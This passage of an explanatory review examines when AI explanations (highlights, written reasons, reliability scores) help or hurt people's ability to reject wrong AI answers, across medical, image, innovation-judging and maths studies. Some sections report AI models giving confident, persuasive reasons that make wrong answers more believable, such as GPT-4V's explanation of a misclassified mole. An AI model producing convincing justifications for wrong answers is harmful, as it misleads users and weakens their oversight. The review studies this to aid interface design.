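Written explanations usually differ from highlights in several ways at once. They may take more effort to check, contain different information or sound more convincing. In the X-ray experiment, they differed in all three ways. The map showed only which areas of the image had influenced the model, while the text could include a sign, its size and its severity, in the language of a radiology report. If doctors accept more wrong findings with such text, any of these differences could be responsible.

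The evidence is clearest for the effort of checking. The drawn and written maze paths contained the same route, and González and colleagues gave listeners and readers the same paragraph. In both cases, people made better decisions when the information was easier to inspect. But effort can't explain why text raised overreliance in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where people took just as long with highlights as with text.

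Additional information can make people more or less likely to accept a wrong answer. A Wikipedia passage made them less likely to accept one because it gave them something to check the answer against, while true observations about an X-ray made a wrong diagnosis more believable. More information also takes more effort to absorb. González and colleagues tested a spoken sentence, written by a person, that condensed the main points of a paragraph. It was as short as the sentence from Wikipedia but denser, and it did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score.

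Researchers have rarely tested the effect of tone on its own. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with predictions accompanied by explanations, including an extremely persuasive version. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. They took longest to respond to the extremely persuasive text, even when timed from the moment the whole text had appeared, so they weren't simply accepting it immediately. But a more persuasive text may also contain more arguments, so tone may not be the only difference.

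Length can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In contrast, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites evidence that less confident phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions.

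A better experiment would vary the three separately. Doctors could see the same location either marked on an X-ray or described in a short, neutral sentence, which would mainly change the effort of checking. Other groups could get that sentence with an added observation or with more confident wording. Comparing these groups with one that saw only the AI's suggestion would show whether each version raised overreliance or merely failed to reduce it. If the confident wording increased acceptance of both right and wrong findings, while the mark on the image reduced acceptance of only the wrong ones, that would suggest that persuasion and the effort of checking both affect reliance.

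## What users do when they cannot check the answer

In the experiments so far, a careful person could often have worked out whether the AI was right, but many users can't, however long they spend. They may not know enough to judge the answer, like a patient reading a diagnosis, or may not have access to the evidence, like a blind person asking about a photograph. Sometimes there is no agreed answer, as when a panel chooses which inventions deserve support.

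### When several answers look plausible

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI's suggestion appeared above the text. About half the participants also saw attribution highlights on the words that counted most for and against the suggestion. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the AI, which was wrong on five of them, and earned a penny per right answer.

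The biographies took similar effort to read but differed in how clearly they pointed to one profession. To measure this, the researchers had participants label some of them without the AI, and noted the share of people, a, who chose the most popular answer. The difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

If everyone agrees, d is 0. If people guess at random among the five professions, a is 0.2 and d is 1. For the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, d ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the same profession, to 0.66, where 47% did.

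Highlights made people less likely to accept the AI's errors on clear biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039). Based on the published coefficients, the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.50, where 60% of people agree without help. Highlights cut the odds of accepting the error by more than half on the clearest biography but raised them by about 40% on the hardest.

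A reader who can see that a biography describes a surgeon will find that the highlighted words do little to support the AI's answer of "teacher". If the biography could describe either a physician or a psychologist, a highlighted word like "patients" fits both, and the reader has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, and the apparent harm on the hardest biographies is only a trend. When the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared agreement with people's unaided answers, highlights made no significant difference in any group. The result is also based on 14 texts, and the statistical model doesn't account for the possibility that highlights work better on some of them for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

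### Hard to solve or hard to check

The maze experiments seem to contradict this, because highlights clearly helped only on the hard mazes. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a task can be hard in two ways. A large maze takes more work, but it has one clear solution and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no more work than a clear one, and extra work may not resolve the ambiguity. If this distinction explains the results, highlights should help when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, and fail when it is hard to check.

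| Task and explanation | Work needed to find the answer | Can the user see the error? | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, drawn route | A lot | Yes, quickly | Clear reduction |
| Hard maze, written route | A lot | Yes, but slowly | No clear change |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Little | Yes, from the user's own answer | Reduction |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Little | Often not | No reduction |

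All four rows fit, as do the easy mazes, where there was little overreliance to reduce. On the biographies, people accepted some errors even when the text was clear.

The table compares different experiments with different participants, and nobody measured how hard the answers were to check. The contradiction may also be smaller than it looks, since neither experiment firmly established how the effect of highlights changes with difficulty. A proper test would vary both kinds of difficulty in one task. For example, people could guess someone's profession from a short or ten-page biography, with either one plausible answer or several. Highlighting the decisive sentence should help most when the biography is long and only one answer is plausible.

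The mazes also show that the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper overstates the case. A user who doesn't know which exit is right can still check whether a route is blocked. Users need to know the answer only when the explanation contains nothing else they can check.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

A diagnosis from a photograph is hard to check, at least for people without training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people whether skin lesions were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or ordinary moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs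 or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

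Every type of explanation increased both the gain and the loss, and text increased them most. The loss was larger with text than with the bare prediction, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.035). Each person saw two wrong predictions, so each format had only about 310 decisions on wrong predictions.

Text explanations gave the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Compared with a prediction alone, they added 4.8 points to the gain from a right prediction and 6.5 points to the loss from a wrong one, so they improve accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). This calculation weights all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. It also makes text explanations look better than they are, because lay people with AI help averaged 75.8% accuracy and would have reached 83.3% by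 accepting every prediction.

GPT-4V's explanations supported the AI's prediction even when it was wrong. For a harmless but irregular mole that the AI had called melanoma, it wrote: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This sounds like a textbook warning sign, and a lay reader can confirm that the mole is uneven without knowing how much unevenness matters. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Vague explanations also convinced non-experts more than specific ones, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. A vague statement contains fewer details that could turn out to be wrong.

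People who can't judge an answer may judge whatever else they notice in the explanation. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-related information. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

The other part of the dermatology study tested 153 primary care doctors, but its accuracy figures can't show how often they accepted the AI's errors. Their task was much harder because they had to name the disease in a photograph with no options to choose from. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and wrong predictions barely lowered this figure. News reports said that the doctors resisted the AI's errors, but accuracy this low has little room to fall, and a doctor who replaces one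 wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before.

Xu and colleagues also compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong, and found more deferential participants among the students. This measure has the same flaw, because it can count people who ignored the AI as deferential. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong. The students may therefore have deferred more or just known less.

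A bare prediction raised the doctors' accuracy by 25.8 points and a written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the difference could be due to chance. The explanation may also have helped the doctors match their confidence to their accuracy, since the correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanation and 0.08 without the AI.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when an AI gave only its predictions and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain is small, but it fits the idea that readers need some knowledge of the subject to test a stated reason.

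### When the user can't see the picture

A blind person who asks an AI about a photograph may know a lot about its subject and still be unable to check the answer. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with sighted participants, who read a question about an image, the AI's answer and its written explanation, but never saw the image. The study tested whether a score for the explanation's quality would help participants decide when to believe the answer.

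They calculated two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of the details in the explanation that really appear in the image. One language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the photo contains a clock, and a model with access to the image answers them. *Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation supports the AI's answer better than the alternatives. If P(x) is the probability, according to another model, that the explanation implies answer x, then

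contrastiveness = P(the AI's answer) / sum of P(x) over all possible answers.

In one example, the AI says a photo was taken at noon, but the right answer is afternoon. Its explanation cites the shadows and a clock on a building, without saying what time the clock showed. Only half of the explanation's details pass the check, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies noon with a probability of 0.98, but also afternoon with 0.72 and morning with 0.01, so contrastiveness is 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a strong sign not to trust the answer.

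On one set of multiple-choice questions, showing the product of the two scores next to the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points. Overreliance fell by 15.4 points and underreliance by 5.3, so people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing either score alone reduced overreliance by only 2 to 4 points. The 15.4-point figure is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of several versions. Each version also had at most about 150 judgements on wrong answers, so the margin of error for the difference is at least 11 points.

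People seem to have followed the score without thinking much about what it measured. When He and colleagues gave the same score a wrong name, or just called it the AI's confidence, the results hardly changed. The results depended on how closely the scores tracked the AI's accuracy, which explained about 60% of the variation in users' accuracy between the versions. A user who can't see the image can't check the score either, so the score helps only to the extent that it is reliable.

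The scores were less dependable on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs. GPT-4o's right answers had a slightly lower combined score on average than its wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance. He and colleagues attribute this to an answer key that rejects some valid answers. They have not tested the scores with blind users.

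### Judging ideas that have no right answer

There is a correct answer to what time of day a photograph shows, even if the user cannot tell, but whether an early invention deserves support is a matter of judgement even for experts. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject 48 entries. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and 156 as community screeners. One group worked alone, one saw an AI's recommendation, and one saw the recommendation with written reasons.

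Evaluators with an AI were 19% more likely to match its recommendations than those without one, especially when it recommended rejection. They followed its written reasons more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. An evaluator can judge consistency without knowing whether an idea will work, but a language model can argue consistently for almost any verdict.

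Evaluators made no better decisions when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only a recommendation. According to the 2025 paper, both AI groups did better than people working alone. In a newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In that version, the reasons made evaluators reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced and overrule the AI less often when it was wrong.

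Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that agreement with the AI was roughly 75% in both groups that received AI recommendations and 54% among people working alone. If those figures are right, most of the extra agreement came from the recommendation, and the AI's reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

"Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with the panel. An evaluator who rejects an entry that the panel liked is disagreeing with experts, but the project might have failed anyway. The experiment therefore shows that written reasons moved evaluators away from the panel on some entries, but not that they made people back worse projects. The result is still worrying for a competition, because an idea rejected in the first round rarely gets a second look.

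An earlier version of the study, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), separated objective criteria from subjective ones. Evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI overruled it more often on objective criteria but agreed with it more often on subjective ones. Closer reading might therefore help people catch errors they can check against facts, but expose them to more persuasion on matters of judgment.

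### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

Developers usually test a language model by how many answers it gets right, which doesn't show whether the reasons it gives help readers spot wrong answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a separate measure for this, called error verifiability.

A rater, who can be a person or a language model, judges whether a model's answer is right, once without the model's reasons and once with them. There are four cases, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the rater's verdict without the reasons is correct. The measure, v_bal, is the share of verdicts with the reasons that are correct, calculated for each case and then averaged across the four. The table gives two models' results on school maths problems.

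| Case | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rater accepted it without reasons | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| Wrong answer, rater rejected it without reasons | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| Right answer, rater rejected it without reasons | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Right answer, rater accepted it without reasons | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| v_bal (average) | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Share of answers that are right | 77.9% | 95.9% |

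A rater who accepts everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, so v_bal is 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 is much more accurate than Llama, but its v_bal is close to 0.5. Raters accepted most of its wrong answers when they saw the reasons, including many they had rejected without the reasons.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be less verifiable. This may be because their reasons are more convincing, or because they no longer make the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to catch whatever the reasons look like. On these maths problems, DeepSeek-V3 made only about eight errors in 200 answers, and those eight determine half its score. The pattern also appears on a test of general knowledge, where DeepSeek-V3 made about 33 errors. But on competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of the answers right, had the highest v_bal.

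The raters in these tests were small language models. They could think before judging a bare answer, but had to judge immediately when the answer came with reasons. They may therefore have stopped catching some errors because they thought less, not because the reasons persuaded them.

The paper also reports that later stages of training leave verifiability flat, but its appendix shows that v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight comparisons between an untuned model and its final version. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers, which raters confirmed more often after training. Wrong answers did not become much easier to reject, and the average of the two shares for them changed by between −0.09 and +0.03.

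Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the reasons in several ways without changing the answers. Numbered steps, simpler wording and a more professional style all lowered v_bal on the school maths problems, but had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Adding cautious wording only to the answers the model was least sure of did little better than adding it to every answer, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

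Two methods worked, and both brought in information from outside the original answer. For maths, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the reasons to point out disagreements, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and notes in the text marked those that were false or impossible to verify, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09. Only language models rated the rewritten answers, so the benefit to people is untested. The disappointing result for numbered steps may not apply to people, since students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found more faulty steps when they saw the steps one at a time.

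The researchers tested whether language models are a fair stand-in for people by having 19 undergraduates each judge 16 maths answers, half of which came with reasons. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the answers with reasons, the average kappa between the models and the students was 0.50, which the researchers call high.

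Most of the agreement behind that figure could come from both groups usually being right. The models were right 84.8% of the time and the students 80.9%. If they made their mistakes independently, they would still agree on 0.848 × 0.809 + 0.152 × 0.191, or about 72%, of the answers. Because half the answers were right, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.43. v_bal, however, depends on models being misled by the same bad reasons as people. The students were right slightly less often with the reasons than without them (80.9% versus 83.6%), a difference of about four judgements.

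### What a designer can do instead

One option is to show users evidence without an argument. This works best if the evidence could count against the AI's answer. In the dermatology study, the similar photographs all had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so a wrong prediction of melanoma came with pictures of real melanomas. When the AI was wrong, lay people did worse with these photographs than with the prediction alone. Photographs of both melanomas and harmless moles would give them evidence that could support or contradict the prediction, but the study didn't test this. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, people often opened source documents when it took only a click. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving doctors references to medical literature, which is similar to how doctors check a colleague's advice. Such references help only users who can judge what they read.

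A reliability score takes less effort to use. The results from He and colleagues are the best evidence for providing one, but they also show a weakness, since people followed the number regardless of its label. A score based only on the model's own confidence is a poor choice. It did not help Zhu and colleagues find the answers that needed a warning, and shading words by their probability did not make Villavicencio and colleagues' participants more accurate.

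The designer can also have a second system check the answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a checker flags 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A user who rejects the flagged answers and accepts the rest has 30% overreliance and 10% underreliance, without checking any answers. If both systems learned the same mistakes and the checker flags only 3 of the wrong answers, overreliance is 70%, but the interface looks just as reassuring. The second system is most useful when it has something the first one lacked, such as a database, another set of attempts or a better view of the image. If it is simply a better model, the designer might do better to have it answer the question instead.

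The last option is to withhold the recommendation, either altogether or until the user has answered. Zhang and colleagues cite a proposal by Tim Miller to have AI help people explore and compare hypotheses without recommending one. But when the AI is better than the user, users do worse if they never see its recommendation. The lay people in the dermatology study were right 69.7% of the time without the AI, about 6 percentage points less than with it, and evaluators working alone did worse than those who saw bare recommendations. In both experiments, keeping the recommendation but leaving out the written reasons would have removed some of the harm with a smaller loss in performance.

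Delaying the AI's recommendation takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. However, final accuracy did not differ clearly between the two orders, and the measure of deference has the problem described above.

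A user's first answer is also useful if they never see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an AI is right 83% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 63% of cases (0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.17), and 92% of those shared answers are right. A clinic could act on these and send the other 37% to a specialist. In practice, errors overlap because some photographs mislead both people and machines, so the true figure would be lower than 92%. Once the person has seen the AI's answer, agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the person may only have followed the AI.
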